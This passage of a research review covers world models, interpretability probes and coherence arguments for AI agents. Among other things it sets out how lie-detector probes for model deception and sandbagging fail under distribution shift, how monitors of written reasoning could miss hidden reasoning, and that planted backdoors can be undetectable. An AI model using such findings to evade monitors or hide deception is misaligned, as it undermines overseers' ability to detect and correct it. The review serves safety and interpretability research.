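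Altair then proposes a limit for policies that run for T steps in every environment in a class, fall short of ideal performance by at most ε, and have a description of at most L bits. Each policy gets a degree of agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. Altair hopes to find a function f(T, ε, L) that gives the lowest degree among these policies, and to show that it approaches 1 as T grows, ε shrinks and L falls towards the length of a real agent's description. Someone could then calculate a network's minimum degree of agent structure from its size, running time and performance.

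Altair doesn't yet call this a conjecture, because most of the terms, including the degree of agent structure, still need definitions. Some policies may perform perfectly in the limit without any agent structure. The answer also depends on the class of environments. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end without a map. For a trained system, we have evidence only about the class it trained on. If the robot could make every delivery in its office by following the left-hand wall, its success there would not be evidence that it has an internal floor plan.

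Even a system that does plan may have no separate world model. Suppose the robot has called the lift ten times and it came promptly eight times. The lift is now worth 1 if it comes promptly and 0 if not, and the ramp is worth 0.6. An ordinary planner would estimate the lift's reliability, store the estimate and compare it with 0.6. A different planner could store only the record of the ten calls and its current plan, which is a probability of taking the lift. It would repeat these steps:

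1. Draw 100 possible values of the lift's reliability, p, at random between 0 and 1.
2. For each value, calculate the lift's advantage over the ramp, p − 0.6, and multiply it by p⁸(1 − p)², which measures how well that value fits the record.
3. Add up the results, and shift the plan slightly in proportion to the total: towards the lift if it is positive, towards the ramp if it is negative.
4. Delete the 100 values.

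If every value of p was equally plausible before the ten calls, the ordinary planner estimates p at 0.75, so it takes the lift. The second planner's shifts also favour the lift on average, and over many rounds it reaches the same decision. But its memory never contains the figure 0.75 or a lasting set of beliefs about the lift, although a researcher could calculate the estimate from the record.

This planner needs far more computation than the ordinary one. A planner can succeed without keeping modelling and planning separate, but training may favour efficient designs, so a proof that the most efficient planners must separate them would be useful.

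### How much of the world is in a policy?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much information a policy gives about its environment if it is optimal for just one goal. Their observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities in an environment with n states and m actions as equally likely. They prove that, for any reward function that isn't constant, learning the optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

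The proof relies on symmetry. With m actions and n states, there are mⁿ policies that pick one action in each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best. Ties are rare enough to ignore, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of them.

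For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. A full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about 0.024 bits for each of them. An observer learns which action is best in each state, but very little about what any action does. If we know that the policy is optimal only in the 12 states that training covered, the total falls to about 28 bits. Harwood and colleagues do not say what form this information takes inside the agent.

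The recovery bounds show that an agent that succeeds at many different goals has to reflect much more of its environment than one that succeeds at only a few. But the extra information depends on the extra goals, and training may have included few of them.

### The board inside an Othello network

Experiments on small networks can test what training produces, because the experimenters know the true world. The best-known case uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs all over the board.

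*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained only on lists of Othello moves, without the rules or any view of the board. There are far too many possible games for it to memorize. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that networks of this kind predict legal moves more than 99% of the time. Probes can read both the state of the board and which discs each move flips from the networks' activations. The flips matter because a world model has to predict what each move will do as well as represent the current board.

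Some of these networks encode the board without using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a single-layer network represented the board, but only deeper networks used the representation to predict moves. In the deeper networks, the information about the board was complete by the middle layers. A probe alone would have found a board in both kinds of network.

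The deeper networks may also use the board less tidily than "a world model" suggests. In 2024 jylin04 and colleagues concluded that an Othello network's computations amount to a "bag of heuristics", and *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites this finding in support of its own results. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looks for heuristics of this kind by fitting decision trees, which are sequences of simple questions about the board, to individual neurons. One such rule might check whether a certain corner is empty, the next square along the edge holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own.

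*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is more favourable, holding that an Othello network has learned a hidden model of the rules and the board. The two descriptions are compatible, since a network could represent the whole board and still use hundreds of local rules to update and consult it. But they suggest different behaviour in unusual positions. A general rule for trapping discs would apply to any line on any board, while a collection of local rules might cover only patterns that were common in training.

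### Taxi routes and detours

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

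They also prove a small necessity theorem. If a model identifies exactly which next steps are legal after every legal sequence, then it has recovered all the rules that determine which sequences are legal. The random program shows that the theorem has no approximate version for average accuracy, because a model can be right about the next step almost always and still represent nothing about the state of the game.

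To test this on a larger scale, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. When a model trained only on shortest routes was given new pairs of start and destination, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Its preferred next turn was almost always legal, and a probe identified the current intersection in 91% of cases.

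Vafa and colleagues then chose pairs of different routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both routes. This model did so only about 10% of the time.

Another test replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones, as if a road closure had forced a detour, but always left the destination reachable. When 1% of turns were replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it was 8%. The average training sequence had about 40 steps, so at the 1% rate only about a third of routes would include any detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one.

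This test kept the city and the task the same but changed the histories. After a detour, the turns so far no longer form part of a shortest route, and the model had never trained on such a sequence. Another transformer, trained on random walks that included many roundabout routes, still completed 97% of its routes when half the turns were detours. It was larger and had more training data, but an equally large model trained on slightly varied shortest routes completed none with that many detours. The greater variety of histories probably made much of the difference.

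The random-walk model's map was still not coherent. It passed the test with pairs of routes only half the time, and when Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a map from its directions, they got streets with impossible orientations and flyovers. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. So a model can cope well with detours without having anything like a street map.

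They found a similar contrast between two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. The two scored about equally on standard tests. But the network trained on championship games usually failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, and it failed immediately when the experimenters forced unexpected moves. The other network handled both situations. Expert players avoid most legal positions, so championship games leave out much of Othello.

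### Orbits without gravity

A network that has a model that works for its training task may not be able to use it for anything else. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this with planetary motion by training a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

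Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict these forces, then used a program to search for a simple formula that fitted its predictions. For five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

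This is good evidence that the network didn't have a law of gravity ready for reuse, but weaker evidence about what it had learned from its training task. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so the training data contained very little information about one of the quantities in the force law. That can't be the whole explanation, because some of the formulas left out the distance, which was available from the positions.

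*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. The earlier experimenters had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by a separate symbol. The network therefore had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned this only roughly. In its internal map of space, a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, too imprecise for calculating accurate distances.

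Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. They supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training examples to stabilize the predictions. A network given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse to the earlier positions and extend it, much as Johannes Kepler did. A network given only the most recent positions instead developed internal representations of Newton's forces. Limiting the available information changed the form of the model, as it does in Wentworth's theorem.

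Both the ellipse and the force law can predict undisturbed orbits, so you can't tell from a network's success at the training task which one it has learned. The difference would matter if a passing star disturbed a planet's orbit. A calculation from forces would still work afterward, but an ellipse fitted to positions from both before and after the disturbance would be wrong.

### Enough of the board

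The 2025 study also suggests that a network with an incomplete model may keep mainly what matters for its training task. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. The networks often got some of the discs wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true one. They also fine-tuned networks on small datasets that gave each board an arbitrary label. These networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves.

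The same study offers limited support for the idea that a bottleneck encourages a more coherent model. On the simple task of tracking a position among five squares, the transformer did worse than four kinds of network that carry a fixed-size memory from step to step, but this pattern did not hold for Othello.

These findings fit the theorems about memory, which show that average success alone guarantees something about a system's internals. Interpretability researchers can therefore expect to find traces of the distinctions that often affect success on familiar inputs. In the delivery robot, they should find some trace of whether the lift is in service, if enough deliveries depend on the lift.

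They have no such guarantee of finding a complete floor plan, a separate component that contains it, or a model that the robot could apply to a new kind of task. If they don't find a floor plan, they can't conclude that the robot is incapable. The taxi model found the shortest route 97% of the time without a coherent map of Manhattan.

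## Do findings about a network's internals hold on unfamiliar inputs?

Suppose researchers run the delivery robot's network on inputs from the office and find a pattern of activations that seems to mean "the lift is busy". They might also find a *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out one step, such as choosing between the lift and the ramp. In the hospital, the same pattern could mean something different, and the circuit could work differently or not at all.

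### How researchers check a finding

The most common check is a probe. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the lift as busy if the total is above a threshold. Researchers choose the weights to fit labelled examples, then measure the probe's accuracy on examples they held back. To test whether the network uses the information, they alter the activations. They can also replace part of the network with something simpler that they understand better, and see whether the output stays the same.

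Each of these checks covers only a sample of inputs. The probe's accuracy is an average over the labelled examples, every intervention starts from activations that some input produced, and researchers compare the simplified network with the original only on inputs they chose. The splicing argument applies here too, because an explanation can match a network on every sampled input and still be wrong about others. Richens and colleagues also note that researchers fit a probe to one agent in one environment and may have to refit it if either changes.

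### A probe that confuses two features

Suppose two numbers in the robot's activations matter. The first, a, is 1 when the lift is busy and −1 when it is free. The second, b, is 2 when the lamp beside the lift is on and −2 when it is off. In the office the lamp is on exactly when the lift is busy, so researchers see only (a, b) = (1, 2) and (−1, −2).

They want a probe, w₁a + w₂b, that gives a positive score when the lift is busy. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ > 0 classify every example correctly. Training methods often favour small weights, and the smallest weights that separate the two pairs by a given amount are in the ratio 1 to 2. With weights of 1 and 2, the score is 5 when the lift is busy and −5 when it is free.

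After the bulb burns out, a busy lift produces activations of (1, −2) and a score of 1 − 4 = −3, so the probe classifies the lift as free. The network still represents the lift correctly, but the probe gives more weight to the lamp because the lamp produces the larger signal.

An intervention based on this probe has the same weakness. Adding (2, 4) to the activations turns (−1, −2) into (1, 2), which changes both features at once. If the robot then takes the ramp, it could be responding to either feature. Researchers could separate the features by setting the activations to (1, −2), but they would first have to suspect that the lamp mattered. No input from the office produces that pair, so this test would also put the robot in an unfamiliar situation.

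A single example with a broken bulb would correct the probe. The smallest weights that give both (1, 2) and (1, −2) a score of at least 1 are 1 and 0, so the probe would not use the lamp at all.

### Simplified networks that diverge from the original

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with replacement models in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The networks were perfect on new strings with familiar arrangements of opening and closing brackets, almost perfect on unfamiliar arrangements, and about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training.

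Friedman and colleagues then simplified the component that selects which earlier bracket to consult. They used 1,000 training strings to find the directions in which its internal vectors varied most, and kept only the top few. With as few as four directions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of strings with familiar arrangements. Their predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar arrangements, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalized.

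Another simplification, which required no data to construct, made the network use only the highest-scoring bracket. This version matched the original on familiar and unfamiliar arrangements and did slightly better on deeper nesting.

The directions with the most variation captured coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. Those features were enough for the familiar strings, but the network relied on finer detail for the unfamiliar ones. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows how such detail disappears in another small network. When experimenters kept only the top two directions, the network could still identify an easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

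Friedman and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was strongest where the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For these predictions, a network with one component simplified agreed with the original 75% of the time in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in an unfamiliar language. More deeply nested Java code made no clear difference, so the loss of agreement depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data.

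They compare this with research on the retina. Some retinal neurons respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so experiments that showed animals simple bars and grids could never have revealed what these neurons do.

### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its designers hope each feature will correspond to a concept people can recognize. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes built from a few of these features would generalize better to new data than ordinary linear probes. They expected an improvement because a probe limited to a few meaningful features seemed less likely to pick up irrelevant correlations.

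The task was to detect harmful requests to the language model Gemma 2 9B. The training set had 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (tricks to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse). The 3,850 prompts in the shifted test came from other datasets and included two jailbreaks that were not in the training set. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

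The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on familiar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

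Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activations lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones, about 27 times as much. As in the bracket experiments, the simplification discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar inputs.

The autoencoder also helped reveal an unintended difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for separating them seemed to detect question marks, since some harmless prompts were questions and all the harmful ones were instructions. The researchers removed such differences from the data before training the probes they reported, so this cleaning may explain part of the linear probe's success. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni,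 Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could identify such correlations about as well.

Even on the data used to fit it, an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

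### Lie detectors under new conditions

Probes for deception have had less success than the probe for harmful requests. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on a language model's honest and deceptive responses in role-played scenarios. They tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. For comparison, they trained other probes on each kind of test data.

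| Test data | AUROC after training on role-play | AUROC after training on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained enough information to detect deception in all three cases, but the role-play probe relied on the wrong parts of it. Yoo and Skapars divided the activations into 100 components and used labelled test examples to find the most useful ones. A probe limited to 8–15 of these, with weights still fitted only to role-play, scored nearly as well as the directly trained probes. They also tried selecting components without labelled test examples, by having an AI model choose them by their apparent meaning. This raised the score for insider-trading reports to 0.881, but the score for sandbagging only to 0.662.

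In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that existing probes confuse with truth. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models. Half of the responses came from models playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. They also used three datasets that separate truth from features that usually accompany it. In one, the model was told to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracked obedience instead of truth would score the wrong answer as more truthful.

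All eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. These conflicting answers served the same purpose as the broken bulb, but researchers can add such examples only for confusions they have thought of.

Lies that a model tells on instruction may also differ from those it tells spontaneously. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed lies from truthful answers, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history. However, all the lies had the same format, so the probe may have learned to recognize the format rather than dishonesty.

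Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave lie-detecting probes information from more and more layers of four language models. Probes with access to more layers were sometimes no better at detecting kinds of lie missing from the training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports difficulties with two ordinary changes, to longer inputs and to conversations with several turns.

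A probe with a high AUROC can also miss most cases when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on records of agents at work, and its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 18.9% of the runs with falsification. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. A company that monitored a million harmless turns a day would get 10,000 false alarms even at the stricter setting. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model as it processed their records, so the test measured what a probe can detect from a transcript, not what was happening inside Gemini.

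Better probes may remove some of these failures. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that use every layer and every position in the text and are trained on more varied examples of deception. These probes were highly effective in a setting where earlier ones had failed. This fits Yoo and Skapars's finding that the information is often present even when a simple probe misses it.

### When is an intervention circular?

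Interventions can create situations that training never included. Suppose researchers change the robot's internal signal from "lift working" to "lift out of service", and the robot takes the ramp. Treating this as evidence of a world model that would also work in a new building risks the circular reasoning that Richens and colleagues warn about. A robot that responds sensibly to a wide enough range of such changes must already have an approximate causal model, so researchers who assume sensible responses have already assumed the model they set out to find.

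If the robot reroutes sensibly in 500 different interventions, that is evidence about those 500 cases. To extend the conclusion to untried interventions, researchers need a reason to expect sensible responses there too. Richens and Everitt's theorem can't provide that reason, because it already assumes low regret.

An intervention's effect on a language model at one strength, or on its own, doesn't establish its effect in other conditions. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer the model towards one task but together steer it towards an unrelated one.

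### What can weights reveal that behaviour can't?

Defenders of interpretability can reply that it still has an advantage over watching behaviour. The robot's weights stay the same when it moves from the office to the hospital, unless someone trains it further. Its behaviour there will follow from those weights and its inputs, so researchers could in principle find a dangerous mechanism before anything triggers it.

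For example, the robot's network might contain a *neuron* (a unit that combines its inputs into one number) whose input x is the minutes the robot has waited for a lift and whose output is max(0, x − 10). A positive output makes the robot try the stairs. If waits in the office never exceed 8 minutes, the output there is always 0. No test of behaviour in the office could distinguish this neuron from one that does nothing, and a probe would have no signal to read. But anyone who reads the weights can calculate that the output will be 5 after a 15-minute wait. Christiano's argument implies that training in the office could not have shaped this neuron, but the neuron might be left over from earlier training in a simulator.

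There is some evidence that auditors can find hidden behaviours in real models from their weights. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned language models with those of the original models, which helped auditors find backdoors and other hidden behaviours. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. The first team had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

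Behaviour may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Monitors that read only the written text could miss more of the reasoning behind an action.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some planted backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights, which limits this reply. Even when nobody has hidden anything, researchers still have to understand the weights they inspect.

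### What would full understanding require?

Researchers who fully understood a mechanism could predict its output on any input. In a sense, a copy of the weights already lets them do this, because they can run the network on that input. But running the network reveals a failure only if they try an input that causes it. To anticipate failures, they need a description that is simple enough to reason about and still matches the network on inputs nobody has considered.

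Recent findings about neurons make this seem more plausible. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. Many researchers had long believed that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts, which is why they turned to sparse autoencoders. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

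Each neuron in a model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the *residual stream*, a running total that later layers take as input. Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

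The vector is part of the weights, so it is the same in the hospital as in the office. The conditions that activate the neuron are harder to know. In one of Shone and Dunlap's examples, a neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who relied on that description might not expect the neuron to matter in a new text about a different John.

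*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well short descriptions predict neuron activations in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, an AI judge could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, measured against random text. Strong activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. This is impressive for descriptions of a few words, but more than a quarter of that damage remained.

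Tigges and colleagues also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Like average regret, this figure can be low despite large failures on rare inputs. Suppose removing the weak activations triples the loss on one kind of text, which makes up 1% of the sample, and raises the loss on everything else by 0.9%. If the loss on both was the same before the removal, the average rises by 0.01 × 200% + 0.99 × 0.9%, or about 2.9%. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the related point that the choice of test prompts matters because interpretability is meant to anticipate novel behaviour in unexpected situations.

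The number of neurons to understand is also large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If researchers described 99% of those 286,000 correctly, they would still have about 2,860 wrong.

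A full understanding of even one behaviour would therefore require at least:

- the exact conditions under which each relevant neuron activates, including weak activations and inputs beyond the range anyone has sampled;
- an account of how the rest of the network uses the results, including the attention components that move information between positions in the text;
- a proof that whatever the description leaves out stays small on every input, since a low average error doesn't guarantee this.

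Readable neurons would help mainly with the first of these. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that the neurons probably don't pack extra features into overlapping directions, but expects that the residual stream does. If so, researchers could understand every neuron and still struggle to work out how their outputs interact.

No one has met these requirements for a large language model. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully but has shifted towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Partial understanding can still be useful for this work. Researchers who found the neuron that sends the robot to the stairs would know to make the robot wait 15 minutes for a lift, even if they didn't understand the rest of the network.

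## Do arguments for coherent agency still go through?

Researchers who can't work out what a particular system wants might still hope to know the general form of its behaviour. According to the *coherence argument*, any sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximized expected utility. Its choices will fit some utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and it will pick the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The argument has three steps:

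1. An agent that breaks certain rules of consistent preference will accept a series of choices that leaves it worse off, by its own standards, than it needed to be.
2. Training, competition and the agent's own efforts to improve remove such losses.
3. Capable agents therefore follow the rules, and any agent that follows them acts as if it maximized expected utility.

The usual rules are four axioms named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Completeness* means that the agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. *Transitivity* means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *Independence* means that mixing the same third option into both A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which one it prefers. *Continuity* means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. An agent's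 preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

Suppose the delivery robot violates transitivity. It prefers errand A to B, B to C and C to A, and will use 1% of its battery to swap an errand for one it prefers. If it starts with errand A, someone can offer it C, then B, then A again. The robot accepts each swap and ends up back with errand A and 3% less battery. Philosophers call this a *money pump*.

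### What training in the office leaves open

Training can remove only losses that can occur during training. Suppose the robot takes the nearer of two errands, unless their distances differ by 30 metres or less, in which case it takes the more urgent one. In the office, its four destinations are 10, 50, 90 and 130 metres away. Any two of these distances differ by at least 40 metres, so the robot always takes the nearer errand and its choices are consistent.

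In the hospital, the robot can go to the pharmacy (100 metres, routine), the laboratory (120 metres, urgent) or the operating theatre (140 metres, emergency). It chooses the laboratory over the pharmacy and the theatre over the laboratory, because in each case the chosen destination is more urgent and only 20 metres further. But it chooses the pharmacy over the theatre, because the pharmacy is 40 metres nearer, so the prankster's trick now works. A spliced policy could behave like this too, but this robot follows a single short rule in both buildings.

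Many utility functions fit the robot's choices in the office. Of the possible rankings of all seven destinations, 210 keep the four office destinations in the robot's order, and infinitely many utility functions fit each ranking. Offering the robot gambles in the office, like those in Amin and Singh's method, would narrow down the utilities of the office destinations, but the hospital destinations could still have any utilities.

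The robot's choices in the hospital form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Training leaves 15 pairs of destinations untested, which allows 2¹⁵, or 32,768, patterns of choice. Only 210 of these patterns, fewer than 1 in 150, are consistent with any ranking. If training picked a pattern at random, the robot would almost certainly be incoherent outside the office.

Inductive bias could make coherence much more likely than that. If the robot's network gives each errand one score and picks the highest, it can't choose errand A over B, B over C, and C over A in any building, because A's score would have to be higher than itself. But the coherence argument doesn't show that training produces such a network.

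Rare cycles can also survive within training, because they barely affect average regret. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a well-trained system will act roughly as if it maximized some utility function when choices are common in training and mistakes cause high regret. In other situations, its behavior may fit a different utility function, or none.

### Does maximizing utility rule anything out?

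Some objections to the coherence argument would apply even to an agent trained in every possible situation. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, points out that any policy maximizes some utility function. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, and U(h, a) a utility function that equals 1 if the policy takes a after h and 0 otherwise. The policy gets 1 at every step, and no other policy does better. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, and nobody could exploit it, although it has no goal in the ordinary sense.

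By the same construction, the hospital robot maximizes a utility function that favours swapping errands in a circle. We can call its choices a mistake only if we assume that its preferences are over outcomes, such as which parcels arrive and how much battery is left. Shah argues that no coherence theorem justifies this assumption. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) agrees that this reasoning is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

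In the comments on Shah's essay, a defender of the coherence argument replies that the objection ignores how AI systems are produced. They argue that strategies that go in circles will score poorly in almost any training environment that evaluates later outcomes, so training will eliminate a preference for circular histories. Another contributor answers that this is a good argument, but a separate one. It uses facts about training to supply the missing premise that outcomes are what matter to the agent.

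The defender's reply works only within the training distribution, because training never penalized going in circles in the hospital. If a utility function can depend on the whole history, every agent is coherent everywhere, so we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence. If the function can depend only on outcomes, coherence does rule out some behaviour, but our evidence of coherence covers only familiar inputs.

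### Can an agent avoid losses without complete preferences?

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) disputes the first step of the argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses. Some of the other cited theorems concern only an agent's beliefs, and another assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms with losses, but they rely on further assumptions that may be false.

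Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose the robot has no preference between delivering Ana's parcel and delivering Ben's. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option, such as delivering Ana's parcel ten minutes sooner, would make it prefer that option. If it still has no preference after the improvement, it has a *preferential gap*, which violates completeness.

A prankster could now offer to swap Ana's parcel for Ben's, and then Ben's for Ana's with a ten-minute delay. If the robot accepts both offers, it ends up worse off than it started. But its preferences don't require it to accept, and it can avoid this outcome by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. So an agent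 could avoid every money pump for completeness without maximizing expected utility.

One commenter replied that the cited theorems are real and that the case against completeness needs to be more compelling. Others prefer a looser definition, which they credit to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this definition, a coherence theorem is any result showing that if an agent avoids a certain kind of self-inflicted loss, it has a certain kind of consistency. This settles what to call a coherence theorem, but someone still has to show that these kinds of consistency together amount to expected utility maximization.

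Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) defends coherence theorems as examples of a wider class of results. Coherence theorems describe what selection produces when it favours agents that are hard to exploit. A reviewer of that programme objected that the theorems assume preferences that are complete, fixed and independent of how the agent reached its present state. Financial markets are fairly hard to exploit, but these assumptions don't describe them well.

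Shah's and Thornley's objections don't depend on the training distribution. If the necessity theorems hold only on that distribution, agents with preferential gaps face another problem, because an agent that learned in the office to remember which options it has turned down may fail to do so in the hospital.

### Would a capable agent notice its own losses?

A weaker version of the argument predicts only a pressure towards coherence, because an agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to correct choices that needlessly sacrifice them. Grace (2021) defends a version of this against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also considers how agents would change if they tended to become more coherent.

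This pressure could operate on unfamiliar inputs, because it comes from the agent's own reasoning. For example, a robot that checked its battery and its list of errands might notice that it had gone in a circle, even if this had never happened in training. As Shah describes the original argument, we shouldn't expect to find such failures in an agent much smarter than us, because it could find any failure that we could.

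But an agent can be far better than people at a task and still miss a weakness that people see easily. The clearest example is in the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, and Go programmers measure this search in *visits*. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

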